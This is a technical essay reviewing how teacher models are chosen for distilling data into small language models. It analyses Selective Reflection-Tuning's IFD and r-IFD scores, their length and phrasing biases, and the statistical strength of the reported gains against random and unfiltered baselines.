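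A language model checked the reasoning in each answer as well as the final result. Its verdict matched the majority verdict of four human annotators on 192 of 200 sampled answers. Some flawed solutions probably passed this check, but too few to explain large differences between teachers.

Even when all the answers were correct, teachers with higher test accuracy did not consistently produce students with higher accuracy. The differences must therefore come from how the teachers wrote the answers, such as which steps they included and how they phrased them.

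However, this design removes the questions that only the better teachers can answer, where a strong teacher should help most. Hu and colleagues kept 6,739 of the 7,473 questions in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, but only 11,258 of the 39,315 in the harder DeepScaleR. They therefore compared how well teachers explain problems that all of them can solve. If a developer wants a student to solve harder problems, a weaker teacher may not produce any correct solutions to train on.

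### Teachers from the student's own family

If familiar writing is easier to learn from, a student should do well with a teacher from its own model family. Xu and colleagues found two clear cases among the 19 teachers they compared. Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-3B each did best when taught by their own instruction-tuned version. The match seems to matter here, because Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct ranked only eighth as a teacher for Minitron. Xu and colleagues point out that this has little practical use, since anyone with access to the teacher already has a tuned version of the student.

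Other results are evidence against a general advantage for teachers from the student's own model family. Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct was the second-worst teacher for its own base model, so familiar writing does not make up for poor answers. The best Llama teacher for Llama-3.2-3B produced a score of 5.5, about half the score with Gemma-2-9b-it as the teacher. Qwen teachers do well with Qwen students, but in Yang and colleagues' table they are also four of the five best teachers for the LLaMA student. Nemotron-Super, which is built on Llama, comes sixth.

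Hu and colleagues took 1,000 questions from each of two datasets. For each question, they picked from nine correct answers the one with the smallest gradient, which would change the student's weights least. When the student was Qwen2.5-3B, a Qwen teacher had written that answer 93.1% of the time, compared with 33.3% expected at random. When the student was Llama-3.2-3B, the Llama teacher had written it about 26% of the time, compared with 11.1% at random. A score that rewards familiarity will therefore tend to favor teachers from the student's own model family, whether or not they are the best teachers.

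### Choosing a teacher and filtering its revisions

A teacher's benchmark score is a weak basis for choosing it. Trying several teachers on a sample of the data is usually better, as is starting with one that has worked well for many students. *In Good GRACES* describes a way to choose that takes less compute, using a score based on the student's gradients, and reports gains of up to 7.4% over using the best-performing teacher. Yang and colleagues also propose a student-based score, the Rank-Surprisal Ratio, as do Hu and colleagues with Student-Centric Answer Sampling.

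A developer with enough computing power may not have to choose a single teacher. When Yang and colleagues combined one set of solutions from each of the 11 teachers, without selecting among them, the student models averaged 52.5, whereas using the best single teacher for each student would have given 50.7. The combined set was 11 times as large as a single teacher's, and most of the gain came from LLaMA-3.1-8B, which rose to 41.5. Qwen-3-14B scored 4.7 points lower on the combined set than with its best teacher.

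*The Quality-Utility Paradox* (2026) gives some support to the idea that a student should also accept or reject each revision. According to the paper, a stronger model's data can help a small model when the style is already compatible, but it does harm when the stronger model improves the logic of a solution and also moves it away from the way the student reasons. A filter that caught such revisions could be useful.

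But a filter usually works with one teacher, whose answers tend to be much alike. The Minitron student's score ranged from 1.5 to 15.0 depending on the teacher, while picking the best of five answers from one teacher barely changed it. Yang and colleagues, who did use a student-based score, found that choosing from three solutions per teacher instead of one raised the average only from 50.5 to 51.3. They also note that solutions from the same teacher differ less in suitability than solutions from different teachers.

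A score that ranks teachers correctly can still rank individual examples badly. Suppose a student learns more from teacher A than from teacher B, and has a lower average loss on A's answers. A's lowest-loss answers could be the simplest ones, which teach the student the least, and keeping only those would make the training set worse.

In all three studies, each question had answers from several capable models, but a student that rejects a revision usually gets the original example instead, which in Alpaca may be wrong or only a few words long. A revision that suits the student badly can still be better than the original.

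## How a student accepts or rejects each rewrite

Selective Reflection-Tuning, which Li and colleagues released in February 2024, adds two checks to the rewriting procedure they had published the year before. The first check scores the new instruction and the second scores the new response, both using the student. If the new instruction fails, the method keeps the original instruction, but if the new response fails, the method drops the whole example from the training set instead of restoring the original response.

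### The algorithm

As before, $(x_0, y_0)$ is the original pair. The student is a Llama 2 base model with 7 or 13 billion parameters, and every score uses its weights from before instruction tuning.

1. The teacher criticises the original pair and writes a new instruction $x_1$ with a draft response $y'$.
2. Of the original pair and the new pair, the one with the higher IFD goes forward as $(\tilde{x}, \tilde{y})$.
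3. The teacher criticises $\tilde{y}$ and writes a new response, $y_{\text{new}}$, to the same instruction.
4. Of the two responses, the one with the lower r-IFD wins.
5. If $y_{\text{new}}$ wins, the pair $(\tilde{x}, y_{\text{new}})$ joins the training set. If it loses, Li and colleagues discard the example.

In symbols, the two choices are

$$(\tilde{x}, \tilde{y}) = \underset{(x,y)\,\in\,\{(x_0,y_0),\,(x_1,y')\}}{\arg\max}\ \text{IFD}_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad y^* = \underset{y\,\in\,\{\tilde{y},\,y_{\text{new}}\}}{\arg\min}\ \text{r-IFD}_\theta(\tilde{x} \mid y)$$

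The student generates no text in these steps. Each IFD takes two passes over the response, one with the instruction and one without, so step 2 needs four passes and step 4 needs two or three more. These passes take little compute compared with generating the teacher's text. But the teacher cannot write the final response until step 2 has selected the instruction. A second student may therefore need some new teacher responses as well as new scores, unless the developer generates responses to both versions of every instruction in advance.

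### Instruction-following difficulty

*From Quantity to Quality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), also known as Cherry LLM, introduced IFD for the simpler task of picking a small part of an existing dataset to train on. IFD is the loss on the response given the instruction, divided by the loss on the response alone. The loss given the instruction can be high because the instruction is hard to follow, or because the response is an unusual string that would be hard to predict in any context. Dividing by the response-only loss is meant to remove the effect of unusual strings.

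A 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the 5% of Alpaca with the highest IFD scored 34.7% on the original AlpacaEval, against 26.5% for the model trained on the whole dataset. Human evaluators preferred its answers in 49 of 100 comparisons and the other model's in 26. But it scored lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 36.5 against 41.7. Choosing examples by highest loss alone, rather than by the IFD ratio, produced a clearly worse model than training on the whole dataset did.

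For Selective Reflection-Tuning, Li and colleagues took a later version of the score from *Superfiltering* (2024), which uses perplexities instead of losses:

$$\text{IFD}_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{\text{ppl}_\theta(y \mid x)}{\text{ppl}_\theta(y)} = \exp\big(L_\theta(y \mid x) - L_\theta(y)\big)$$

A score below 1 means the instruction makes the response easier to predict, and a score of 1 means it makes no difference.

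Suppose the student's loss on an original response is 2.00 with the instruction and 2.40 without it. The IFD is $e^{-0.40}$, or 0.67. For the teacher's new pair, the losses are 1.00 and 1.15, so the IFD is $e^{-0.15}$, or 0.86. The new pair scores higher, so it goes forward as the "harder" one. Yet the student's loss with the instruction has halved, and its perplexity has dropped from 7.4 to 2.7. The score rose because the new instruction lowers the loss by only 0.15 per token, compared with 0.40 for the old one.

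Something like this will often happen when a teacher rewrites data, because revised responses are much more predictable than the originals even without an instruction. That leaves less loss for any instruction to remove. In the example, the original instruction removes a sixth of the loss. If the new instruction also removed a sixth, IFD would still rise from 0.67 to 0.83. The 2023 version of the score, the ratio of losses, would be 0.83 for both pairs.

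The two versions can rank the difficulty of the same pairs in opposite orders. If a new instruction cut the loss from 0.70 to 0.50, the ratio of losses would be 0.71, lower than the original's 0.83, and the student would keep the original. The ratio of perplexities would be 0.82, higher than the original's 0.67, and the student would accept the revision. Both versions remain in use. *Quality over Quantity* (2026), which selects training examples for writing Verilog, a language for designing circuits, uses the ratio of losses.

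That paper also discards any example with an IFD of 1 or more, because an instruction that doesn't help predict its response probably doesn't belong with it. Li, Zhang and colleagues also set a limit of 1. The rule in Selective Reflection-Tuning has no such limit, so a teacher's draft that answers a different question and scores 1.05 would be chosen over an original that scores 0.67.

The later steps reduce the harm, since the teacher writes a new response to the selected instruction. But step 2 always computes IFD on a response the student will never train on, because either $y_{\text{new}}$ replaces that response or the whole example is dropped. This may be why choosing the higher score in step 2 has so little visible effect on the finished data. For both Alpaca and WizardLM, Li and colleagues report that the average IFD after selection is the same as after unfiltered revision, to two decimal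 places.

### What a high IFD means

Li and colleagues take a high IFD to mean that an instruction is difficult for the student. The best evidence for this comes from Li, Zhang and colleagues, who counted verb-object pairs in Alpaca's instructions. Among the 5% of examples with the highest IFD, the most common pairs were "write story", "generate story" and "generate list". Among the 5% with the lowest, they were "rewrite sentence", "edit sentence" and "change sentence". Li, Zhang and colleagues conclude that instructions with a high IFD call for creativity and deep understanding.

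The lists fit another explanation just as well. An instruction to edit a sentence contains the sentence, and most of the response repeats it, so the instruction makes the response much easier to predict. An instruction to write a story allows many good responses, so it does little to help a model predict the one in the dataset. On this view, IFD measures how loosely an instruction constrains its response rather than how difficult the task is. Translating a dense legal contract is harder than writing a short story about a dog, but the contract helps a model predict its translation, so the translation would probably have the lower IFD.

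Fu, Hamman and Dutta (2025), in *T-SHIRT*, rewrote the score as an average over the $n$ tokens of the response, which makes it easier to see what contributes to it:

$$\text{IFD} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \Delta_t\Big), \qquad \Delta_t = \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

If the instruction makes every token 1% more probable, IFD is 0.99. Selecting for high scores below 1 would rank this example near the top, even though its response hardly depends on the instruction. Many tokens depend this little on the instruction. For example, once a response has mentioned a famous scientist called Albert, the next word is easy to predict whatever the instruction was. In Alpaca-GPT-4, a version of Alpaca with responses by GPT-4, between 22% and 28% of response tokens had a $\Delta_t$ within 0.01 of zero, depending on the scoring model.

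The score also reacts to changes unrelated to difficulty. For example, Fu and colleagues replaced "average" with "mean" in an instruction that asks for the average of four integers. Its IFD dropped sharply, though the arithmetic is the same.

Other researchers interpret the score in different ways. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) uses it as a proxy for difficulty. Average IFD rose from 0.64 to 0.68 after a model refined the instructions in a dataset, and the paper takes this as evidence that the refined data was no easier. *How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training* (2025) treats a high IFD as a sign of an ambiguous or unhelpful instruction, and uses GPT-4o to rate difficulty separately. *Towards Automatic Continual Learning* (2025) takes a high score to mean that the instruction strongly influences the response. This is the opposite of what the formula implies, and is hard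 to reconcile with the paper's own statement that instructions give little or no benefit when the score is above 1.

The word "unhelpful" is closest to the formula, as long as it means only that the instruction does little to predict the response. For example, the instruction "Write a story" is clear but unhelpful in this sense.

A high-IFD example might still be a good one to learn from. In a related test, Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, placed one example in a model's prompt and measured how much it lowered the IFD of similar examples. They compared the top 10% of examples by this measure with the top 10% by IFD. The overlap was 10.1% for Alpaca-GPT-4 and 14.4% for WizardLM, while chance would give 10%. Across the full rankings, the two measures were moderately correlated, at 0.39 and 0.26 respectively.

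Even so, models trained on the 10% of data with the highest IFD beat models trained on all of it in each of Han and Huang's four pairwise comparisons. IFD can therefore help choose data even if it doesn't measure difficulty. But this evidence comes from ranking examples within one dataset, whereas Step 2 compares an original with a teacher's rewrite, which usually differs in length and style as well as in what it asks for.

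### Guessing the instruction from the response

The second score reverses the direction. Li and colleagues took the idea from Humpback, a method in which a model writes instructions to fit existing texts. They wrap the response in a request to guess which instruction it answers, written here as $q(y)$, and measure how far this helps the student to predict the real instruction:

$$\text{r-IFD}_\theta(x \mid y) = \frac{\text{ppl}_\theta(x \mid q(y))}{\text{ppl}_\theta(x)} = \exp\big(L_\theta(x \mid q(y)) - L_\theta(x)\big)$$

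Suppose the student's loss on an instruction is 2.5 with no context, 2.2 given the old response and 1.6 given the new one. The old response has an r-IFD of $e^{-0.3}$, or 0.74, and the new one has an r-IFD of $e^{-0.9}$, or 0.41. The student accepts the new response because its r-IFD is lower.

The figure of 2.5 made no difference to this result. Both responses answer the same instruction, so $L_\theta(\tilde{x})$ is the same for both and cancels:

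$$\underset{y}{\arg\min}\ \exp\big(L_\theta(\tilde{x} \mid q(y)) - L_\theta(\tilde{x})\big) = \underset{y}{\arg\min}\ L_\theta(\tilde{x} \mid q(y))$$

Step 4 therefore keeps the response from which the instruction is easiest to guess. Dividing by the perplexity of the instruction alone matters only when comparing different instructions, where it can mislead. Average r-IFD for Alpaca is 0.50 after unfiltered revision and 0.36 after selection. This drop doesn't necessarily mean that responses match their instructions much better, because the average perplexity of the instructions alone also rises, from 13.6 to 19.8, and a larger denominator lowers the ratio. For WizardLM, r-IFD falls only from 0.41 to 0.39.

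Li and colleagues call a low r-IFD a sign of "feasibility", meaning that the student can learn from the example. In one of their two illustrations, the instruction is "Reverse a linked list" and the response is a short Python function. The r-IFD is 0.148, so the response makes each token of the instruction 6.8 times as probable on average. The other is the question about the type of the sentence "I drove to the store yesterday", with the answer "Declarative sentence." Its r-IFD is 0.921, so the response makes each token of the instruction only 1.09 times as probable on average.

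The two-word answer scores badly because it reveals so little of its question. The function scores well partly because of its names. It is called "reverse", and its variables include "head" and "next", standard terms for linked lists. Replacing these names with single letters would make the instruction harder to guess, though the function would work equally well. Feasibility probably doesn't explain the difference in scores, since a student could surely learn to produce the two-word answer at least as easily as the function.

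Guessing a question from its answer is a different ability from answering the question. Someone who reads a proof that there are infinitely many primes can easily say what it proves, but may have no idea how to write one.

A response also scores better if it restates the question. A longer answer to the grammar question might begin, "The sentence 'I drove to the store yesterday' is a declarative sentence because it makes a statement." If the quoted words are half of the instruction's tokens, and repeating them lowers their average loss from 4.0 to 0.5, the average loss on the whole instruction falls by 1.75. r-IFD then drops from 0.92 to 0.16, close to the score of the linked-list function. The explanation after "because" may be worth learning from, but the quotation could account for nearly all of the improvement in the score.

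*QAQ* (Lei, Ma et al., 2026) tests this most directly. It scores about 310,000 machine-written programming examples by the negative logarithm of r-IFD. In one of the examples with the lowest r-IFD, about 0.03, the question is how to convert "a gritty sulla matrix" into "a fairly crisp supra array". The question is nonsense, and the response repeats its invented terms before giving generic code. At the other extreme, an example with an r-IFD of 1.14 pairs the message "Hi!" with a rambling offer of help that begins mid-sentence.

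Lei and colleagues ranked each example against others whose questions were about equally predictable, then trained a 6.7-billion-parameter coding model on different quarters of the data. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on four coding benchmarks.

| Quarter used for training | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest r-IFD | 73.2 | 70.1 | 70.1 | 57.1 |
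| Second-lowest r-IFD | 77.4 | 72.6 | 71.4 | 58.5 |
| Highest r-IFD | 72.6 | 67.7 | 65.3 | 54.8 |
| Random | 73.8 | 69.5 | 68.5 | 57.7 |

The examples with the highest r-IFD were the worst to train on, so the score seems to detect responses that don't fit their instructions. But the examples with the lowest r-IFD were about as good as a random quarter, and the next quarter was better on every benchmark. These are single runs, and HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the 4.3-point gap there is seven problems. Still, the results give little support for always preferring a lower score.

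Lei and colleagues compared different examples, while step 4 compares two responses to the same instruction. Repetition could matter more in step 4, because a two-word original answer is too short to repeat anything.

### Two scores that favor long responses

Step 2 prefers pairs in which the instruction says little about the response, and step 4 prefers responses that say a lot about the instruction. These rules pull in opposite directions. If the student's probabilities were fully consistent, Bayes' rule would make the total help equal both ways:

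$$\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y) = \log p(x \mid y) - \log p(x) = I$$

The quantity $I$ is the pointwise mutual information of the instruction and the response, a measure that Li, Zhang and colleagues mention as related to IFD. For an instruction of $m$ tokens and a response of $n$ tokens, IFD is $e^{-I/n}$ and r-IFD is $e^{-I/m}$. A pair can have both a high IFD and a low r-IFD only if the response is long compared with the instruction.

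For a 20-token instruction, a 60-token response with an $I$ of 12 has an IFD of 0.82 and an r-IFD of 0.55. A 400-token response with an $I$ of 20 has an IFD of 0.95 and an r-IFD of 0.37, so the longer response does better on both scores. Real models are not this consistent. Lei and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.252 between the two scores in their data, so the formula suggests the likely bias but can't predict individual scores.

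Choosing examples by response length, which needs no model, can work about as well as choosing them by IFD. When Fu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5% of Alpaca-GPT-4, the examples with the highest IFD gave an average score of 46.94 over eight benchmarks, and those with the longest responses gave 46.82. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the longest responses were slightly ahead, at 56.88 against 56.81. The two methods may still have picked quite different examples.

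The selected data shows less bias towards long, repetitive revisions than the formula suggests. For Alpaca, the average response is 346 tokens after selection, compared with 377 after unfiltered revision. For WizardLM, the average length is about the same. The similarity between instruction and response falls slightly for both, whereas a strong bias should raise both length and similarity. These averages are harder to interpret because selection also brings back some original instructions. A bias towards length would also mostly help long revisions beat short originals, and unfiltered revision accepts all of those revisions anyway.

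### Statistics instead of verdicts

Li and colleagues chose not to ask another model which version was better, because a judge's preferences might not match the student's needs. The student can't easily judge for itself either, because a base model hasn't learned to respond to such a request, and training it to do so would change its weights. Its losses can be computed without that training. They are also the same every time, don't depend on which version comes first, and take less compute than generating text.

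These are good reasons to compute something from the student, but they don't show that IFD or r-IFD is the right thing to compute. Li and colleagues decided that a higher IFD and a lower r-IFD were better. The opposite rule would use the same losses from the same student and make the opposite choice every time. Saying that the student selects its own data is therefore a little misleading, because the researchers decided how to use its measurements.

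There is also some evidence against insisting on the student's original weights. In the 2023 paper, Li, Zhang and colleagues briefly trained the student on 1,000 varied examples before computing any scores. When they skipped this stage, the scores picked less useful data, although the top 10% of Alpaca still gave a better model than the full dataset. Training on 300 examples was enough for a clear improvement. So the model closest to the untrained student was not the best one to score the data. This doesn't refute Li and colleagues' argument, because training a model to follow instructions is different from training it as a judge. The 2023 paper presents using the base model directly as a practical compromise that saves a stage of training.

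### What discarding removes

With the 7-billion-parameter student, the final step cuts Alpaca by 29%, from 52,002 examples to 37,114, and WizardLM by 34%, from 70,000 to 46,325.

Li and colleagues discard these examples to keep the responses consistent in style. Otherwise, the student would train on a mixture of long, orderly revisions and original answers that may be only a few words long. This reason is less convincing when step 2 has accepted a new instruction, because the losing response is then the teacher's own draft, which the prompt also required to be as detailed as possible.

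As a result, no original response ever reaches the training set. The comparison in step 4 only determines whether the new response is included. If the teacher turns a good short answer into a bad long one and the original scores better on r-IFD, the student trains on neither.

This makes the standard for a new response depend on the one it replaces. Suppose step 2 has kept the original pair and the revised response has an r-IFD of 0.50. The example is dropped if the revision replaces the linked-list function, because it would have to score below 0.148, but kept if it replaces "Declarative sentence", where it only has to score below 0.921. The dataset is therefore more likely to lose an example when the original response is clear and informative than when it is vague. WizardLM's original responses were longer and more detailed than Alpaca's, and it lost a larger share of its examples, but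 the datasets differ in too many other ways for this to be strong evidence.

A fixed limit on r-IFD would apply the same standard to every revision, and Lei and colleagues' results suggest that setting both a minimum and a maximum might work even better. Neither method would test whether a response is true.

Discarding examples also makes the method harder to test. Li and colleagues run ablations, which remove or replace parts of the procedure. In these, a gain over unfiltered revision could come from choosing better instructions, dropping poor responses, or dropping examples that were not worth including in any version.

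## What the student's selection adds to unfiltered rewriting

Rewriting the data accounts for most of the improvement that Li and colleagues report, and the student's selection among the rewrites adds much less. The table gives win rates on the original AlpacaEval for 7-billion-parameter models.

| Dataset | Original data | Unfiltered revision | Student selection | Examples, unfiltered | Examples, selected |
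|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 26.46 | 76.99 | 79.58 | 52,002 | 37,114 |
| WizardLM | 67.64 | 78.88 | 83.48 | 70,000 | 46,325 |

For Alpaca, selection accounts for 2.59 of the 53.12 points gained, or about 5%. Points are harder to gain near the top of the scale, but selection's share is still only 6% in log-odds, which adjust for this. For WizardLM the share is 29%, mainly because the original data was better, so rewriting added less. These shares are rough because the models trained on original data also use an older base model. That difference doesn't affect the gains over unfiltered rewriting, which are 2.6 points for Alpaca and 4.6 for WizardLM.

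Li and colleagues report 83.21 for the selected WizardLM model in another table. The difference amounts to two or three of the 805 prompts, so it hardly matters.

Each win rate in the last two columns of scores has a standard error of 1.3 to 1.5 points. If the errors were independent, the Alpaca gain (20 more wins) would be 1.3 standard errors and the WizardLM gain (37 more wins) would be 2.4. The errors are probably correlated, because all the models answer the same prompts and some prompts are easier to win than others, so the true uncertainty in each gain is likely somewhat smaller. Even so, the Alpaca gain could easily be due to chance.

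Selection barely changes scores on the multiple-choice benchmarks. The average over four of them falls from 56.2 to 56.1 for Alpaca and rises from 56.2 to 56.8 for WizardLM.

Selection reduces the compute needed to train the student. The student makes three passes over its data, and selection removes about a third of that data without lowering the win rate. It doesn't reduce the teacher's compute, because the teacher still has to write the revisions that the student rejects.

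### Head-to-head comparisons

Li and colleagues also compared their full method directly with simpler versions of it, using WizardLM data, with GPT-4 as the judge. They ran the comparison on 218 prompts and then on a larger set of 1,030, which combines five existing test sets and includes the first 218. The table gives the full method's wins, ties and losses against each alternative. The *p*-values are from sign tests on those counts.

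| Opponent | 218 prompts | *p* | 1,030 prompts | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 150–40–28 | <0.001 | 738–126–166 | <0.001 |
| Revised instructions only | 143–51–24 | <0.001 | 688–196–146 | <0.001 |
| Revised responses only | 72–93–53 | 0.11 | 360–388–282 | 0.002 |
| Unfiltered revision of both | 68–97–53 | 0.20 | 329–434–267 | 0.01 |
| Random acceptance | 81–94–43 | <0.001 | 401–416–213 | <0.001 |
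| Selection by coherence | 75–96–47 | 0.01 | 360–444–226 | <0.001 |
| Selection by perplexity | 64–99–55 | 0.46 | 307–438–285 | 0.39 |
| IFD only | 58–107–53 | 0.70 | – | – |
| r-IFD only | 74–96–48 | 0.02 | – | – |

A sign test drops the ties and treats each remaining comparison as a coin toss. If two models were equally good, wins $W$ and losses $L$ would differ only by chance, and for samples of this size the quantity

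$$z = \frac{|W - L| - 1}{\sqrt{W + L}}$$

would follow a standard normal distribution closely. Against unfiltered revision on 218 prompts, $z = 14/11 = 1.27$. Two equally good models would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five.

The evidence for a difference is stronger with 1,030 prompts. The full method wins 329 of the 596 decided comparisons (55%, $p$ about 0.01). This result isn't independent of the smaller set's, because the larger set contains the smaller one. If Li and colleagues reused their verdicts from the smaller set, the other 812 prompts gave 261 wins, 337 ties and 214 losses ($p$ about 0.03).

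The counts in each row of the larger table add up to 1,030, but most of the printed win rates don't match them, which affects this conclusion. On Li and colleagues' scale, where 1 is parity, the counts give 1.060 for unfiltered revision, but the printed rate is 1.044. For random acceptance, they give 1.183 instead of the printed 1.149. If the printed rate for unfiltered revision is right and the counts are wrong, the full method is ahead by about 45 comparisons instead of 62, and $p$ rises to about 0.07.

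The same inconsistency affects the perplexity version, in which the student accepts a revision if its perplexity has improved. Li and colleagues argue that this version comes closer to the full method than unfiltered revision does, and conclude that selection can "definitely further improve the model's performance". The counts from the larger test support this, giving 1.021 for perplexity and 1.060 for unfiltered revision. But the printed rates are 1.050 and 1.044, which put perplexity slightly behind. In the smaller test, perplexity is ahead by the equivalent of six comparisons out of 218. Li and colleagues report no direct comparison between the two models, so there is little basis for "definitely".

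Selecting by perplexity may also be nearly the same as not selecting, since most revisions are probably more predictable than the originals. If so, the full method may add little to unfiltered rewriting, because it has no clear advantage over perplexity selection in either test. It could still have a small advantage that 1,030 prompts are too few to detect.

IFD seems to account for whatever the two scores achieve together. The full method beats IFD alone by only five comparisons out of 218, which is well within chance, but it beats r-IFD alone by 26. Against the full method, r-IFD alone does somewhat worse than unfiltered revision, though this indirect comparison is too noisy to show that r-IFD does harm. The r-IFD step discards a third of the data, and these results provide no good evidence that discarding it improves the model.

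Li and colleagues don't say exactly what the single-score versions do. "IFD only" could mean using IFD to choose the instruction and then accepting every new response, or using IFD for both choices. In the first case, the student trained on all 70,000 examples and did about as well as it did with 46,325.

GPT-4 may also overstate the differences between these models. Three people compared the selected WizardLM model with the original on 108 of the 218 prompts, and by majority vote the selected model won 57, tied 23 and lost 28. That gives a score of 1.27 on Li and colleagues' scale, compared with 1.56 from GPT-4's verdicts on all 218 prompts. The share of ties is similar, but people preferred the original model's answer about twice as often as GPT-4 did. People did not compare selection with unfiltered revision. If they also saw only half the advantage that GPT-4's verdicts show there, it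 would be very hard to notice.

### What the random arm tested

The clearest result in favor of the student's scores is that the full method beats random acceptance by 401 to 213. This would be stronger evidence if the two procedures differed only in how they chose revisions, but they probably also differed in what they did with the rejected ones.

In the full method, an example leaves the training set when the new response loses. Li and colleagues say only that the random version randomly chooses "whether to accept improved data", and they blame its poor result on a "blind mixture of data". They don't say whether rejecting a new response removes the example or keeps it with the old response.

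The other results suggest that the random version kept old responses. If it had discarded them, every response in its training set would be a revision, and the instructions would be a random mix of old and new. Li and colleagues trained two models on revised responses, one with the old instructions and one with the new. On the larger test, these models finish 78 and 62 comparisons behind the full method. A random mix should finish somewhere near them, but the random version finishes 188 behind.

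A smaller training set could explain part of this gap, since random acceptance would leave only about half the examples. But when Li and colleagues cut their selected data to a random 30%, the AlpacaEval score fell by only 3.5 points. The gap between unfiltered revision and the full method on the same benchmark, which corresponds to the 62 comparisons, is larger than that, so halving the data is unlikely to account for another 120 comparisons.

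If the random version did keep old responses, close to half its training set was text the teacher had not improved. Its worse performance would then mainly confirm that revised responses are better than the originals, which the comparison with the original data had already shown. It would be weak evidence of whether IFD and r-IFD select the right revisions.

The coherence version, which chooses by the similarity between instruction and response, also does worse than unfiltered revision. Revision raises WizardLM's average similarity only a little, so this rule would keep the original in many cases. Most of the table fits the explanation that a version does worse when it keeps more of the original responses.

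### Missing controls

A fairer random baseline would draw 46,325 examples from the 70,000 unfiltered revisions. The student would train on the same number of examples, all with revised responses, for the same number of steps. If that model matched the one trained on the selected data, the student's scores would have added nothing.

Li and colleagues didn't run this test, but they did train models on parts of the selected WizardLM data, using either the examples with the highest IFD or a random sample of the same size.

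| Share of selected data | Examples | AlpacaEval, highest IFD | AlpacaEval, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 926 | 74.29 | 72.13 |
| 5% | 2,316 | 77.78 | 76.40 |
| 10% | 4,632 | 78.43 | 77.11 |
| 30% | 13,897 | 82.48 | 79.73 |
| 100% | 46,325 | 83.21 | 83.21 |

The random column gives some of the better evidence for selection. A random 30% of the selected data scores 79.73, slightly above the 78.88 for all 70,000 unfiltered revisions. Scores also rise with the amount of selected data, so a smaller training set isn't an advantage by itself on this benchmark. A random 46,325 of the unfiltered revisions would therefore probably score no higher than all 70,000, which would leave the selected data about 4 points ahead. But this assumes that unfiltered data behaves like selected data as it shrinks. Random removal wouldn't help if the unfiltered data contains many poor examples, and it might lose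 almost nothing if the data contains many near-duplicates.

The IFD subsets score 1.3 to 2.8 points higher than the random ones across the four sizes. Their multiple-choice average is also higher at every size, although by only 0.1 at the largest. The gaps are consistent, but the subsets overlap, so the four comparisons are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

A second missing control is repeated training. Li and colleagues report a single score for each model, which suggests that they trained the selected and unfiltered models once each. If so, the $p$ of 0.01 applies only to those two models. It indicates that the better one would probably win again on new prompts, but not that the data made the difference, because two models trained on the same data also differ.

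Li and colleagues' results hint at how large such differences might be. The models trained on the 50% and 70% of selected data with the highest IFD both score 81.47, about a point below the model trained on 30%, while the model trained on the full set scores 83.21. Adding data probably doesn't first hurt and then help. Variation of 1 or 2 points between runs would explain the pattern and would be nearly as large as the whole Alpaca gain.

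Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, measured the variation by fine-tuning a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model three times to reason in Greek. They changed only the random seed, which sets the order of the data and the starting values of the weights they trained. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a range of 7.7 points, which was larger than the effect of any single change they had made to the data or the training recipe. The test invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

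The figure may not apply to Li and colleagues' models. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained small add-on matrices in a model that uses only part of its weights for each token, and their low score came from a single run that often failed to give its answer in the requested format. Three runs also give a very imprecise estimate of the spread. But their formula for the number of runs needed is general. To detect a true difference $\Delta$ nine times out of ten at the usual 5% level, when scores vary between runs with standard deviation $\sigma$, each version needs about

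$$n = 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

training runs. If $\sigma$ on AlpacaEval were 2 points, confirming the 4.6-point WizardLM gain would take 4 runs of each version, and confirming the 2.6-point Alpaca gain would take 13. If it were 1 point, one run each would be enough for WizardLM and 4 for Alpaca. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 50,000 examples is now cheap enough that any of these would be practical.

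Two other comparisons would help separate the effects of the method's parts. One would let the student choose the instructions but accept every new response. The other would keep only the third of the examples that the student now discards. If those turned out to be just as good for training, r-IFD would not be a useful filter.

### Selection against random choice in larger datasets

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested student-based scores against proper random baselines in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, though not on a teacher's rewrites. They used two datasets far larger than Alpaca: OpenHermes 2.5, with over a million examples, and the English part of WildChat, with about 440,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT. They picked 10,000 examples from each dataset with each of six methods, and also drew 10,000 at random five times. They then trained Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B on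 every selection. None of the six methods, which include IFD, depends on a stronger model to rate the data.

The table shows average scores over tests of reasoning, mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following.

| Student and dataset | Five random draws, range | Random, mean | IFD | Best of the six methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, OpenHermes | 57.0–59.3 | 58.1 | 55.1 | 59.6 |
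| Llama-3-8B, OpenHermes | 51.6–54.0 | 53.0 | 48.7 | 53.5 |
| Qwen2-7B, WildChat | 58.5–59.6 | 59.2 | 57.4 | 60.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, WildChat | 52.8–54.4 | 53.4 | 53.1 | 54.6 |

IFD did worse than the worst random draw in three of the four cases. Xia and colleagues attribute this to text length, since short texts tend to have very high perplexity. The instructions that IFD picked from OpenHermes averaged only 42 tokens.

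They conclude that no method significantly beat random selection, with $p$-values from 0.30 to 0.92. But their statistical test was a poor choice because it ranked the scores from all the benchmarks together. These scores range from below 35 on one benchmark to above 80 on another, and such large gaps would hide almost any difference between methods.

A simple count supports their conclusion better. A method no better or worse than random selection would beat all five random draws one time in six. Six methods in four settings make 24 attempts, so about four should succeed by luck, and five did. About four should also have fallen below all five draws, but ten did, which suggests that the methods were more likely to do harm than good.

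Xia and colleagues think the main problem is a loss of variety. A score that ranks examples one at a time can fill the training set with similar ones, while a random sample keeps the mix of the whole dataset. When they grouped the OpenHermes examples by topic and took the highest scorers from each group, selection by loss improved by 3.2 points for Qwen2 and 4.9 for Llama 3. IFD improved by 2.4 points for Llama 3 but fell by 0.5 for Qwen2. Taking the longest examples from each group worked better than any of the six methods for Llama 3, scoring 56.2 on OpenHermes and 55.5 on WildChat, but did no better than random selection for Qwen2.

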